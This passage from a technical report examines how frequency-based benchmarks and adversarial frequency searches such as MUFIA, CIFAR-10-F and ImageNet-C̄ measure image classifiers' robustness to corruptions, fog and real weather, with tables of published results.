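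CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected set of photographs for the same ten categories as CIFAR-10. Its average power spectrum differs from that of the original test images mainly at low frequencies, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues group it with fog, frost and snow. However, photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so almost any two collections will differ most there. The result therefore does not show that test sets made by adding low-frequency noise imitate the change from one collection to the other.

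CIFAR-10-F is more useful for diagnosing a model's weaknesses than for predicting its performance in use. It can show which frequency bands give a model trouble, even if its corruptions don't resemble those the model will encounter. Sun and colleagues similarly write in the 2021 version of their paper that the suite should "complement (and not replace)" existing benchmarks. To predict performance, a tester would still have to know how often changes in each band occur in use.

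### Searching for harmful combinations

A fixed test set covers only the changes its designers thought of, usually one at a time. In *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions*, Machiraju, Herzog and Frossard (2023) argue that real pictures often combine several changes, such as blur and altered brightness, and that nobody can build a dataset for every combination. Their method, MUFIA, searches for a harmful combination automatically. For each picture and model, it strengthens some frequencies and weakens others to make the model give a wrong answer. It leaves the colour information unchanged, and a penalty keeps the result similar to the original.

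The altered pictures look softly blurred, darker or brighter. On a common measure of perceptual distance, where 0 means identical, they average between 0.08 and 0.18 on CIFAR-10. The standard corruptions average about 0.13 and reach at most about 0.45. On ImageNet, the altered pictures' distances are 0.20 to 0.24.

Machiraju and colleagues tested ordinary networks and models that score highly on the standard corruptions. The high-scoring models included PRIME, which trains on random spatial, spectral and colour transformations; Card, a group of networks with most of their connections removed; and DeiT-B, a vision transformer.

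| Images and model | Clean | Standard corruptions | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.25% | 73.46% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, PRIME | 93.06% | 89.05% | 2.27% |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 95.83% | 89.09% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Card | 96.56% | 92.78% | 38.71% |
| CIFAR-100, PRIME | 77.60% | 68.28% | 0.76% |
| CIFAR-100, AugMix | 78.90% | 65.14% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100, Card | 79.93% | 71.08% | 13.31% |
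| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.72% | 39.48% | 0.71% |
| ImageNet, PRIME | 75.30% | 56.40% | 0.45% |
| ImageNet, AugMix | 77.34% | 49.33% | 0.44% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | 81.38% | 67.55% | 6.75% |

Card leads AugMix and PRIME by less than four points on CIFAR-10-C but by more than 36 after the search, even though the search changed Card's pictures more than those of the other models. The standard score therefore barely reflects a large difference between Card and the other two.

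The test cannot distinguish the ordinary CIFAR-10 network from AugMix because both score 0%, although AugMix makes far fewer mistakes on the standard corruptions. Telling them apart would require a search with a tighter limit on the change.

The comparison can't show why Card does better, because the models differ in network design as well as training. Card also combines several networks, which may make the search harder. The accuracy left after a search is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst change, because a better search might lower it further. Card's 38.71% could therefore reflect real robustness, a search that missed more damaging changes, or both.

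### Which frequencies the search changes

Machiraju and colleagues also found that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the search typically fooled most models by altering mainly high frequencies. For Card, it also altered low frequencies heavily, which made objects hard to see, but it still often failed to fool the model. On ImageNet, the search had to change low frequencies for every model.

They conclude that the first group of models has a high-frequency bias, which in this report's terms is a sensitivity to high frequencies. The similarity penalty complicates this conclusion. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so altering these makes the new picture's spectrum much less like the original's. A search that has to preserve similarity will therefore favor high frequencies for almost any model. Because the same penalty applied to all the models, the difference between Card and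 the others is more informative than the preference for high frequencies itself.

### Worst cases and averages

The score after a search answers a different question from an average over corruptions. Let $a(x,q)$ be 1 if the model classifies picture $x$ correctly after change $q$, and 0 otherwise. The two scores are

$$\text{average case}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_q\,a(x,q),\qquad \text{worst case}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\min_q\,a(x,q)$$

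If a model fails on only one of 100 possible changes to each picture, and that change differs from picture to picture, its average accuracy is 99% but its worst-case accuracy is 0%. In the same way, AugMix can have 89.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 0% after the search.

Fog and other natural corruptions are not chosen to fool a particular classifier, so the average is closer to what a user would meet, provided that the listed corruptions resemble the user's conditions. The worst case matters more when someone is trying to fool the model, or when a single failure would have serious consequences. It also shows that a model with a good average can still do badly on some mild changes in blur and brightness. It does not show how often such failures would happen, so Card's 38.71% is not an estimate of its accuracy on difficult photographs.

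### Costs and overfitting

The table compares the tests on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss | Work for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C̄ | Improvements that depend on likeness to the standard corruptions | Weaknesses outside its ten corruptions | 500,000 classifications |
| CIFAR-10-F | The band in which a model is weak | Harm from blur, warps or lost contrast | 1.92 million classifications |
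| MUFIA | Harmful combinations for one model | How often they would occur, and changes other than filtering | 1 million search steps |

A search step takes more computation than a classification, because the computer must also work out how to change the image next. Machiraju and colleagues allowed MUFIA up to 100 steps per image, but it usually needs fewer. In their tests on a small ordinary network, ten steps were enough to fool it completely.

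Corrupting ImageNet takes much more computation. Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, and a single corruption at one severity took up to about six hours on 80 processors. ImageNet-C̄ has 50 such combinations. Saving the corrupted images avoids repeating this work, but compressing them can change the results. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022) left an ImageNet counterpart to CIFAR-10-F for future work. Their code repository, *FourierMix*, offers the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 versions for download.

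Developers could overfit to any of these tests. ImageNet-C̄ is a public list, so they could add similar effects to their training images, deliberately or through years of trial and error. A single formula generates all 192 sets in CIFAR-10-F, so training on noise from that formula with a random centre would prepare a model for the whole collection. MUFIA adapts to each model, so there is no list to learn, but a developer could train against the search or build a model that gives it poor guidance without being any more robust.

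Mintun and colleagues suggest treating augmentations as a training set and corruptions as a test set. Both sets are tiny, with often about ten basic transformations in the first and 15 corruption types in the second. Ordinary practice would then call for using different corruptions for validation and testing. Their selection procedure can produce a new set when the old one is no longer useful, and LAION-C, which a later section covers, supplies new corruptions for models trained on web images.

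They warn that ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions are too similar to the main 15 for this purpose. The warning applies to *BIRD* (2025), which trains teacher models to be robust to the main 15 and then tests their students on the four extras as a measure of generalised robustness. Two of the four, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble corruptions used to train the teachers.

### Use in papers from 2025 and 2026

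The standard corruptions are still commonly used. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) defines robustness as the average accuracy over all 19 standard types, including the four extras. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also uses the 19 types, with random samples of 100,000 corrupted images. Both scores therefore depend on the frequency mix of the original list.

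Some researchers have adopted ImageNet-C̄. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses it in experiments and notes that augmentations can overfit to specific types of corruption. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) include it among eight benchmarks, but not CIFAR-10-F or MUFIA.

Their results show a new reversal. The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE) of three training methods, where lower is better. TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen transformation to each training image, and Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

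| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 |

TrivialAugment is the best of the three on ImageNet-C and the worst on ImageNet-C̄. Mixup trails it by 1.4 points on ImageNet-C but leads it by 4.1 points on ImageNet-C̄.

Yang and colleagues' own method selects the early parts of a network that respond most steadily to corrupted images and builds varied copies of them during training. It lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C for all 11 ImageNet models in their main comparison, by an average of 3.7 points. On ImageNet-C̄, it lowered the mCE for seven models and raised it slightly for four, with an average reduction of 1.1 points. The AugMix model's mCE fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C̄.

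Their summary score averages four test sets, two of which apply the same 15 standard corruptions to different photographs, so half of the score still comes from the original list. AugMix improves the summary score by 2.5 points but does slightly worse in the only column with Mintun and colleagues' corruptions.

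## Where frequency fails to predict robustness

A corruption's frequencies alone do not determine which training protects against it. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training with noise that had the same spectrum as fog, and accuracy on fog fell at every severity.

### Training on noise with fog's spectrum

They built "fog noise" from the single-wave images $U_{i,j}$ of the Fourier heat map:

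$$\sum_{i,j}z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

Each wave gets an independent random strength $z_{i,j}$, and $\sigma_{i,j}$ matches the typical size of that wave in fog's difference images. On average, fog noise therefore contains as much of each wave as fog does.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
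| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Average accuracy over the five fog severities was 90.0% for the naturally trained model and 75.5% for the model trained with fog-like noise. Training with ordinary Gaussian noise, whose spectrum is very different from fog's, gave 71.9%. Some of the loss with fog-like noise may have little to do with fog, since the gap from the natural model is already five points on the mildest fog and the comparison doesn't include accuracy on clean images. But the gap widens as the fog thickens. From severity 1 to severity 5, the natural model lost 22 points and the model trained with fog-like noise lost 45.

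The model trained on fog noise was more robust than the natural model to single low-frequency waves but still did worse on fog, so its heat map would not have predicted the failure.

### What an average spectrum leaves out

The average amplitude spectrum measures how much of each wave a corruption adds or removes, but not the phase, which determines where the crests fall. Among other effects, fog weakens the photograph, which adds a negative copy of it to the difference image. The waves in that copy line up exactly with the photograph's own, while the waves in fog noise can fall anywhere.

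In the four-by-four picture from the earlier sections, the slow wave has a coefficient of 0.15. Halving the contrast subtracts 0.075 and leaves a weaker wave in the same place. Adding a random wave of size 0.075 instead can leave a coefficient of any size between 0.075 and 0.225, and can shift the phase by up to 30 degrees. Across a whole photograph, halving the contrast reduces the power above zero frequency to 25% of its original value, while noise with the same difference spectrum raises it to 125% on average.

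Random phases also remove spatial structure. A sharp edge forms only where waves of many frequencies line up, and waves with independent random phases almost never do. A corruption that hides part of each picture can also have the same average spectrum as a weaker one spread over the whole picture.

These differences affect what a model should learn. Losing contrast weakens the slow waves but preserves their pattern, so the model should learn to recognize a fainter version of it. Fog noise makes the slow waves unreliable, so the model should give them less weight. A model that does this may well stay accurate when a slow wave is added, yet miss information that real fog leaves intact. This would explain why the heat map and the fog results disagree, although Yin and colleagues did not test it.

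Another proposed explanation is that models can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. The filtering experiments described earlier support this, since accuracy fell much faster when low frequencies were removed. The hypothesis explains why training on low-frequency noise hurts performance, but it doesn't imply that every low-frequency augmentation must fail.

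### Contrast changes as training

Saikia and colleagues trained their low-frequency expert by taking a model trained with AugMix and training it for 15 more epochs (passes through the training images), with contrast changes in place of AugMix's usual operations. On the 100-category version of ImageNet-C, this reduced errors on fog, frost and brightness as well as contrast, without reducing accuracy on clean images. When they repeated this on the full ImageNet, starting from a model trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, clean error fell from 24.2% to 23.4% and mCE from 53.6 to 52.8.

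The average gains are small, and some of the improvement comes from contrast itself, which the model had trained on. The gain on fog matters more. In the simple model given earlier, fog weakens the photograph and adds a cloudy pattern. Contrast training imitates the weakening, while fog noise at best resembles the cloudy pattern. Together, the two experiments suggest that networks mainly need to learn to handle the loss of contrast.

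Contrast training also reduced errors on some kinds of noise but increased them on blur. The frequency spectrum of contrast changes gives no reason to expect either effect, and Saikia and colleagues conclude that the trade-offs are "more nuanced" than those of high-frequency augmentation.

Another experiment by Yin and colleagues gives the asymmetry hypothesis some support. For each of 13 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, they trained a model on the other corruptions and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise, from 57% to 85% on frosted glass blur and from 82% to 90% on contrast. On fog it rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, even though the training included contrast and brightness changes. The natural model scored 96.3% on clean images, so fog accuracy could have risen by about six points. Perhaps the noise in the training mix cancelled the benefit of the contrast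 changes.

### Blur and noise

A mild blur and independent noise change almost the same frequencies, but undoing them requires opposite operations. On a 32-pixel image, a one-pixel Gaussian blur reduces a wave with eight cycles to about 29% of its amplitude. Restoring that wave means multiplying it by 3.4, which would also amplify any noise at that frequency by the same factor. Removing noise weakens fine waves, including those the blur has already weakened.

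The distinction also shows up in a classifier's accuracy, even though a classifier doesn't need to restore the image. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to natural training, in percentage points, calculated from Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results.

| Corruption | Gaussian augmentation | Low-pass front end |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | +28.8 | +5.7 |
| Shot noise | +24.6 | +6.7 |
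| Frosted glass blur | +23.7 | +30.9 |
| Gaussian blur | +6.3 | +16.6 |
| Zoom blur | +1.2 | +9.4 |
| Defocus blur | −0.9 | +6.1 |
| Motion blur | −3.6 | +5.3 |

Gaussian augmentation helps greatly with noise but hardly at all with most blurs. Frosted glass blur is an exception because it shuffles pixels and so partly acts like noise. The front end helps with both noise and blur, but more with blur, probably because a network that never receives fine detail is affected little when a blur removes it.

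Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, reports that L2 regularization improved a network's accuracy at low resolution but made it fall faster under Gaussian noise. L2 regularization, or weight decay, penalizes the squared size of a network's weights. Lu trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a fairly strong penalty and with none. The penalty raised accuracy from 92.0% to 94.5% on clean images and by more than six points at low resolution.

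Lu attributes both effects to a preference for low frequencies. To measure it, Lu took the Fourier transform of the small filters in the first layer and compared their high-frequency energy before training, $E_0$, with the energy after training, $E_1$:

$$\text{SSR}=1-\frac{E_1}{E_0}$$

This spectral suppression ratio was −4.46 without the penalty and −1.40 with it, so high-frequency energy grew to 5.5 and 2.4 times its initial value, respectively. The ratio alone can't establish a shift towards low frequencies, because weight decay shrinks weights in general. Halving every weight in a filter, for example, would cut its high-frequency energy to a quarter without changing which frequencies it favours.

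Even if the shift is real, the frequency account does not easily explain the noise result. Gaussian augmentation and the low-pass front end both make models depend more on low frequencies, and both improve accuracy on noise. Lu suggests that the penalised network has become too specialised in smooth, clean signals and has lost redundant features that would help when noise disturbs the low frequencies too. The evidence comes from one network design, one dataset and one penalty strength, as Lu partly acknowledges, but it suggests that two models can both favour low frequencies and still respond to noise in opposite ways.

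### Similarity to the test corruptions

Mintun and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that an augmentation helps when some of the images it produces resemble the corrupted test images. They measure resemblance with the features $\phi(t)$ introduced in the previous section, which describe the average change that a transformation $t$ causes in a network's last hidden layer. For an augmentation method from which they draw a set $A$ of random transformations, and a corruption $c$ whose random details vary, the minimal sample distance is

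$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\left\lVert\phi(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\phi(c)\right\rVert$$

The distance is measured from the average corruption to the closest sampled augmentation. If three sampled augmentations lie 7, 5 and 2 units from the average fog, the distance is 2. Mintun and colleagues chose this measure because of a small experiment in which they trained models on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. As the share of impulse noise fell, the error on it stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. The distance between the average of the training mixture and the average of impulse noise rose steadily over the same range, so it predicted error poorly.

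The main test used 512 models, one trained on each possible subset of nine basic image operations (five geometric and four involving colour). For each CIFAR-10-C corruption, it compared the models' order by distance with their order by error. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders agree exactly.

| Corruptions | Rank correlation of distance with error |
|---|---|
| Impulse, shot and Gaussian noise | 0.90, 0.83, 0.76 |
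| Motion, defocus, zoom and frosted glass blur | 0.86, 0.83, 0.77, 0.69 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.77 |
| Fog, frost, contrast and snow | 0.68, 0.66, 0.66, 0.65 |
| Pixelation, JPEG compression and brightness | 0.35, 0.33, 0.27 |

Twelve of the 15 correlations exceed 0.6. Some are easy to explain. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something that looks like motion blur, and including horizontal shifts in training reduced both the distance to motion blur and the error on it. Including "Solarize", which can create bright pixels, did the same for impulse noise. But the distance did not predict AutoAugment's error on fog.

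Mintun and colleagues also varied similarity within a single method, AugMix. They sorted 100,000 of its transformations by distance to the test corruptions and trained on selected subsets. Training on about 100 of the closest transformations was enough to beat ordinary AugMix, by roughly one point at best, while training on the most distant ones lowered performance by about five points. This is better evidence than the correlations that similarity affects robustness, because all the transformations came from the same procedure.

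### Separating similarity from frequency

Transformations that look alike often have similar spectra, so most of these results fit both the frequency explanation and the similarity explanation. Mintun and colleagues allow that frequency may affect errors independently of similarity. Separating the two effects requires augmentations that have a spectrum similar to a corruption's but don't look like it, or that look like it but have a different spectrum.

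Fog noise matches fog's spectrum but not its structure. Training on it doesn't improve robustness to fog, which is evidence against explaining robustness by frequency alone and is what one would expect if fog noise lies far from fog in the feature space. But dissimilarity alone explains only the lack of a benefit. Mintun and colleagues found that adding dissimilar augmentations usually does little harm if similar ones are also present, so a loss of 14.5 points needs another cause, such as the model learning to rely less on low frequencies.

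Neither explanation easily accounts for an older experiment. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-50 on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They then tested it on uniform noise, which adds an independent random amount to each pixel. Both kinds of noise have nearly flat spectra and look much alike to people. The network's accuracy on uniform noise was at chance, 6.25% with 16 categories, although a network trained on uniform noise did better on it than people.

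The pictures with uniform noise were also grey and had only 30% of their original contrast, which made the test harsher because the noise was about 3.3 times as strong relative to the picture. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), adding low-contrast images to the training data did not solve the problem, nor did adding filtered and rotated images. But Geirhos and colleagues applied one type of distortion at a time in training, so those networks were never trained on low-contrast pictures with salt-and-pepper noise. In the milder conditions of CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy on impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise, from 54% to 83%.

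A defender of the similarity account could reply that the two noises may look alike to people but differ in a network's features. The minimal sample distance uses the same network features as the distance between averages that Mintun and colleagues used to choose their new corruptions. The distance between averages placed blue noise far from impulse noise despite their similarity. But if similarity has to be measured with a network, a designer can't tell by looking whether an augmentation resembles a test corruption. A distance taken from the layer just before the classification may also partly reflect how much a corruption disturbs classification, which is close to what the distance is supposed to predict.

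A cleaner test would make two training versions of each benchmark corruption, one with the same amplitudes but scrambled phases, and one with a small feature distance from the original but a different spectrum. Comparing models trained on the two versions would show how much the spectrum and feature distance each contribute to robustness. Fog noise is already the scrambled-phase version of the fog corruption.

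### Measures of a model's frequency bias

Another test of the frequency account is whether a model's frequency bias predicts its robustness. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 models that were trained differently. They measured each model's reliance on low or high frequencies as its accuracy on images that kept only those frequencies, averaged over four cutoffs and divided by its accuracy on clean images. Their corruption-robustness score averaged results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C̄ and a set of naturally difficult photographs.

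Across all the models, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with that score. But among adversarially trained models, more low-frequency bias went with worse corruption robustness, while among the rest it went with moderately better robustness. High-frequency bias correlated positively with the score across all the models, although the benefit levelled off early, and even the model with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only about 9% of the high-pass images.

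Yang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that several assumptions about bias and robustness do not hold. The study refutes the idea that relying on low frequencies makes models more robust in general. It is weaker evidence against the trade-off described in this report, in which relying on low frequencies helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. Robustness averaged over both kinds of corruption could show no correlation with low-frequency reliance even if the trade-off were strong. Testing the trade-off would require a separate correlation for each type of corruption, such as noise, blur or fog.

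Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* that a strong correlation between frequency sensitivity and robustness to adversarial attacks can also mislead. They studied networks trained to respond to images somewhat as areas of the human visual system do. They measured each network's frequency sensitivity, which they call reliance, by how the energy of successful attacks was spread over the spectrum. The share of energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness, and the share below 3.5 cycles had a correlation of 0.87.

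Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the brain-guided networks' frequency bias directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases outside a chosen band, leaving only that band informative. Models steered towards 28–56 cycles became more sensitive there but were less robust than ordinary models, and stronger steering reduced their robustness further. Steering towards low frequencies improved robustness modestly, even though it shifted sensitivity much more than brain guidance had. Steering towards both bands together also reduced robustness. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequency is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations and not the main cause of robustness. Attacks differ from fog and noise, so the result does not transfer directly to corruption benchmarks, but there too a frequency shift could be mistaken for the cause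 of robustness.

### Pruned and augmented models

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for a single measurement that would predict accuracy on corrupted images. They used three network designs on CIFAR-10, removed between 50% and 95% of the weights by several pruning methods, and trained on clean images, AugMix images or images with Gaussian noise. For each combination, they fitted lines relating accuracy on a corruption to various model properties.

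The simplest property was clean accuracy. Another was the Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the pixels. They also designed measures that treat amplitude and phase separately. To test sensitivity to amplitude, they keep the phases of one photograph and change its amplitudes towards those of another in 100 steps:

$$\mathbf{a}(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{a}_0+\lambda\,\mathbf{a}_1,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

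On CIFAR-10, only the lowest 40% of the frequencies are changed. The object stays recognisable, so a robust model's prediction should change slowly along the path. The measurements are how rapidly the predictions fluctuate and how far along the path the prediction first changes. The phase test keeps the amplitudes and changes the phases, which destroys the object.

No measurement consistently predicted robustness. Clean accuracy was often a good predictor for low-frequency corruptions, but not for pixelation, Gaussian noise or impulse noise. One group of pruning methods, which search for a useful smaller network among the random initial weights, improved robustness to high-frequency corruptions. Among those models, the ones with higher clean accuracy were sometimes less accurate on noise. The Jacobian norm rarely helped predict robustness. The amplitude and phase measures sometimes did, but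 they left most of the differences on high-frequency corruptions unexplained. They were much better predictors for the large pretrained models in the next section.

Matching frequencies between training and test did help. Models trained with AugMix did better on contrast and defocus blur, and those trained with Gaussian noise did better on Gaussian and impulse noise. The other measurements also predicted accuracy better when the spectra matched. But these examples don't show that frequency explains robustness better than similarity does. Gaussian noise in training resembles Gaussian noise in the test in every respect, and fog noise shows that a matching average spectrum is not enough.

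### How much frequency predicts

Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results show what the frequency label can still predict. The table gives the range of accuracy changes, in percentage points, for three methods that make a model depend less on fine detail. Like the earlier table of band averages, it sorts the corruptions as Sun and colleagues did.

| Training | Clean images | High (5 types) | Mid (6 types) | Low (4 types) |
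|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | −2.6 | +10.7 to +28.8 | −3.6 to +23.7 | −25.2 to +3.3 |
| Adversarial | −9.0 | +5.3 to +15.0 | −4.3 to +23.4 | −17.3 to −2.5 |
| Low-pass front end | −3.9 | +4.0 to +18.4 | +2.4 to +30.9 | −13.1 to +1.8 |

All 15 results on high-frequency corruptions are improvements. Ten of the 12 results on low-frequency corruptions are losses, and the two exceptions are both results on snow. The frequency label therefore predicts the direction of the change well for these two groups, but not reliably for mid-frequency corruptions. It predicts the size of the change poorly.

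The low-frequency losses also look less general when compared with the loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on clean images and by less on brightness (7.9), contrast (5.3) and snow (2.5). Only its loss on fog was larger. With Gaussian augmentation, the loss on brightness was about the same as on clean images, and the loss was much larger only on fog and contrast. On this benchmark, most of the low-frequency loss beyond the clean loss comes from fog and contrast, which both reduce image contrast. The heat maps and the smooth noises in ImageNet-C̄ show a weakness to low frequencies without any loss of contrast, but on the smooth noises it amounts to only a few points.

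Yin and colleagues likewise conclude that frequency and robustness are most strongly connected for high-frequency corruptions. If a method reduces a model's reliance on fine detail, we can expect it to help with noise. Fog, frost, snow and brightness share a low-frequency label, but that label is too coarse to predict robustness to each of them, so each needs its own test.

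## Real-world image changes and recent large models

A benchmark's average predicts accuracy in use only if its corruptions resemble the changes a deployed model will meet. Let $\pi_b$ be the share of altered images in use whose change lies mainly in band $b$, and let $A_b$ be the model's average accuracy on them. Then

$$\text{expected accuracy on altered images}=\sum_b \pi_b\,A_b$$

The ideal spectral profile therefore has weights $w_b=\pi_b$ and matching severities. These weights differ between a hospital scanner and a car camera, and an even split across the bands would suit either only by chance. Choosing the weights requires evidence about which frequencies real changes affect and which a task depends on.

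### Newly collected photographs

CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set of about 2,000 photographs, which researchers collected by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as possible. It differs from CIFAR-10 mainly at low frequencies. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues could not use difference images to measure this difference, because the new photographs have no clean versions to subtract. For each of the ten categories, they averaged the power spectra of the old and new photographs separately and subtracted one average from the other. They then averaged the ten results.

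Working within categories prevents a different mix of frogs and trucks from affecting the result. But the method measures something different from the spectra of the corruptions. If $X$ is an old photograph and $Y$ a new one, the two quantities are

$$\text{corruption: }\mathbb{E}\,|F_{C(X)}-F_X|^2,\qquad \text{new collection: }\mathbb{E}\,|F_Y|^2-\mathbb{E}\,|F_X|^2$$

The second formula leaves out phase, so it would not detect any change that moves objects without altering the amplitudes. It can also put a familiar corruption in a different frequency band. The table applies both formulas to a one-pixel Gaussian blur of the idealised 32-pixel photograph, whose amplitude falls as $1/f$. Each row gives the size of the change as a percentage of the largest value in that row.

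| Method | 1 cycle | 4 cycles | 8 cycles | 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the difference image | 5% | 56% | 100% | 49% |
| Difference in average power | 100% | 76% | 38% | 10% |

The blur counts as a mid-frequency change under the first method and a low-frequency change under the second. So CIFAR-10.1's low-frequency label does not mean it belongs in the same group as fog and brightness, whose labels come from difference images.

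Chance could also produce the pattern. If the power at each frequency varies from photograph to photograph by about as much as its average, the averages for 2,000 new photographs and 10,000 old ones would typically differ by about 2.4%, even if both sets came from the same source. In the idealised photograph, 2.4% of the power at one cycle is about six times the entire power at 16 cycles. Dividing each difference by the original power at that frequency would give a fairer comparison.

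Accuracy results also show how this natural change relates to the benchmark. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, experimented with CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions. They replaced the activation function in its ResNet-50 image network with a smoother one, then trained the network further on CIFAR-10. A setting called $\beta$ controls the smoothness, and $\beta=1$ gives the original function.

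To measure sensitivity, they gradually blended one frequency band of a photograph towards the same band of another photograph, added up the changes in the model's score, and divided by the size of the change in the image. Their high band starts at 80% of the maximum frequency. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, leaves out shot noise and impulse noise.

| $\beta$ | High-band sensitivity | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Nine corruptions | Seven without noise |
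|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.06 | 96.0% | 90.2% | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 96.2% | 90.9% | 79.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.45 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 81.3% | 89.9% |
| 0.7 | 1.36 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 89.4% |

The network with $\beta=0.7$ has the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and the lowest average on the corruptions. The low average is mainly due to shot noise, on which accuracy fell from 38.6% to 26.2%. A developer who used the corruption average to choose between this network and the original would pick the one that does worse on new photographs. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 test photographs, so a difference of one point is weak evidence, but the gain from the first row to the last is 2.1 points.

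The drop on shot noise is surprising, because this network is less sensitive to high frequencies than the original. A band of fine detail from another photograph is evidently a poor substitute for random noise.

### Driving in fog, rain and snow

Saikia and colleagues tested their pair of experts on images of real weather. The task was to classify labelled objects cut out of road scenes. They trained the networks on the clear-weather part of BDD100k and used DAWN, a set of 1,000 images with severe fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, only for testing.

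The table gives error rates on the objects. For comparison, the first results column gives each method's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C, measured before the extra training on road scenes.

| Model | ImageNet-C mCE | Clear | Fog | Rain | Sandstorm | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.7 | 5.3% | 26.3% | 16.1% | 30.3% | 21.5% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 53.6 | 4.9% | 19.4% | 10.9% | 21.6% | 13.6% |
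| Two such models | 51.9 | 4.9% | 19.0% | 10.8% | 21.4% | 13.5% |
| Two experts | 47.9 | 4.7% | 17.7% | 10.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% |

The synthetic benchmark ranks these four correctly for every kind of weather, which is encouraging, although the last three are closely related. Weather does not account for the whole gap between clear and bad conditions. DAWN has no clear images, so those come from BDD100k, and the cameras, places and picture quality may differ too.

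The individual synthetic corruptions were less informative than the average. The experts matched the pair of ordinary models on ImageNet-C's snow and fog, but on real images they made about a fifth fewer errors in snow and 7% fewer in fog. On synthetic contrast changes, the experts' error was 35% of AlexNet's, compared with 46% for the ordinary pair. Real fog and snow reduce contrast, so training on contrast changes may explain the gain on real images, but the experts' other training could have contributed.

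Rain and snow in BDD100k raised a standard network's average error only slightly, from 5.8% in clear weather to 7.4%. A benchmark for ordinary driving might therefore give bad weather much less weight than a benchmark for sandstorms and heavy fog would.

Networks like these rescale their internal features using averages from the training images. Saikia and colleagues also adapted the networks by recomputing these averages on unlabelled DAWN images. This cut the standard network's error from 23.5% to 16.8%, almost as low as the 16.4% that AugMix and DeepAugment reached without adaptation. Much of the damage apparently came from a general shift in the network's features, which could be corrected without learning new ones. The experts still had the lowest error after adaptation, at 12.4%.

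Methods that improve corruption scores do not reduce error on every natural image change. On ObjectNet, where objects appear in unusual positions and settings, the standard network's error was 72.3%. With AugMix and DeepAugment, which had lowered the ImageNet-C score by 23 points, the error was 72.4%, and with the two experts it was 70.8%. But on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, AugMix and DeepAugment cut the error from 63.9% to 53.2%.

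### Measuring the spectrum of real weather

The DAWN results include errors by type of weather but no spectra of the weather itself. Measuring those spectra the way we can for synthetic corruptions would require images of the same scene with and without fog, taken from a fixed camera, because even a small movement would spoil the comparison. Moving a 224-pixel image by two pixels produces a difference at 56 cycles that is twice as strong as the photograph's own detail at that frequency, by the formula for shifts given earlier.

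Optics gives some idea of what to expect from fog. In the usual model, light from an object at distance $z$ fades by a factor $t=e^{-kz}$, where $k$ is the fog's density, and scattered light of brightness $A$ takes its place:

$$C(X)=tX+(1-t)A,\qquad D=(1-t)(A-X)$$

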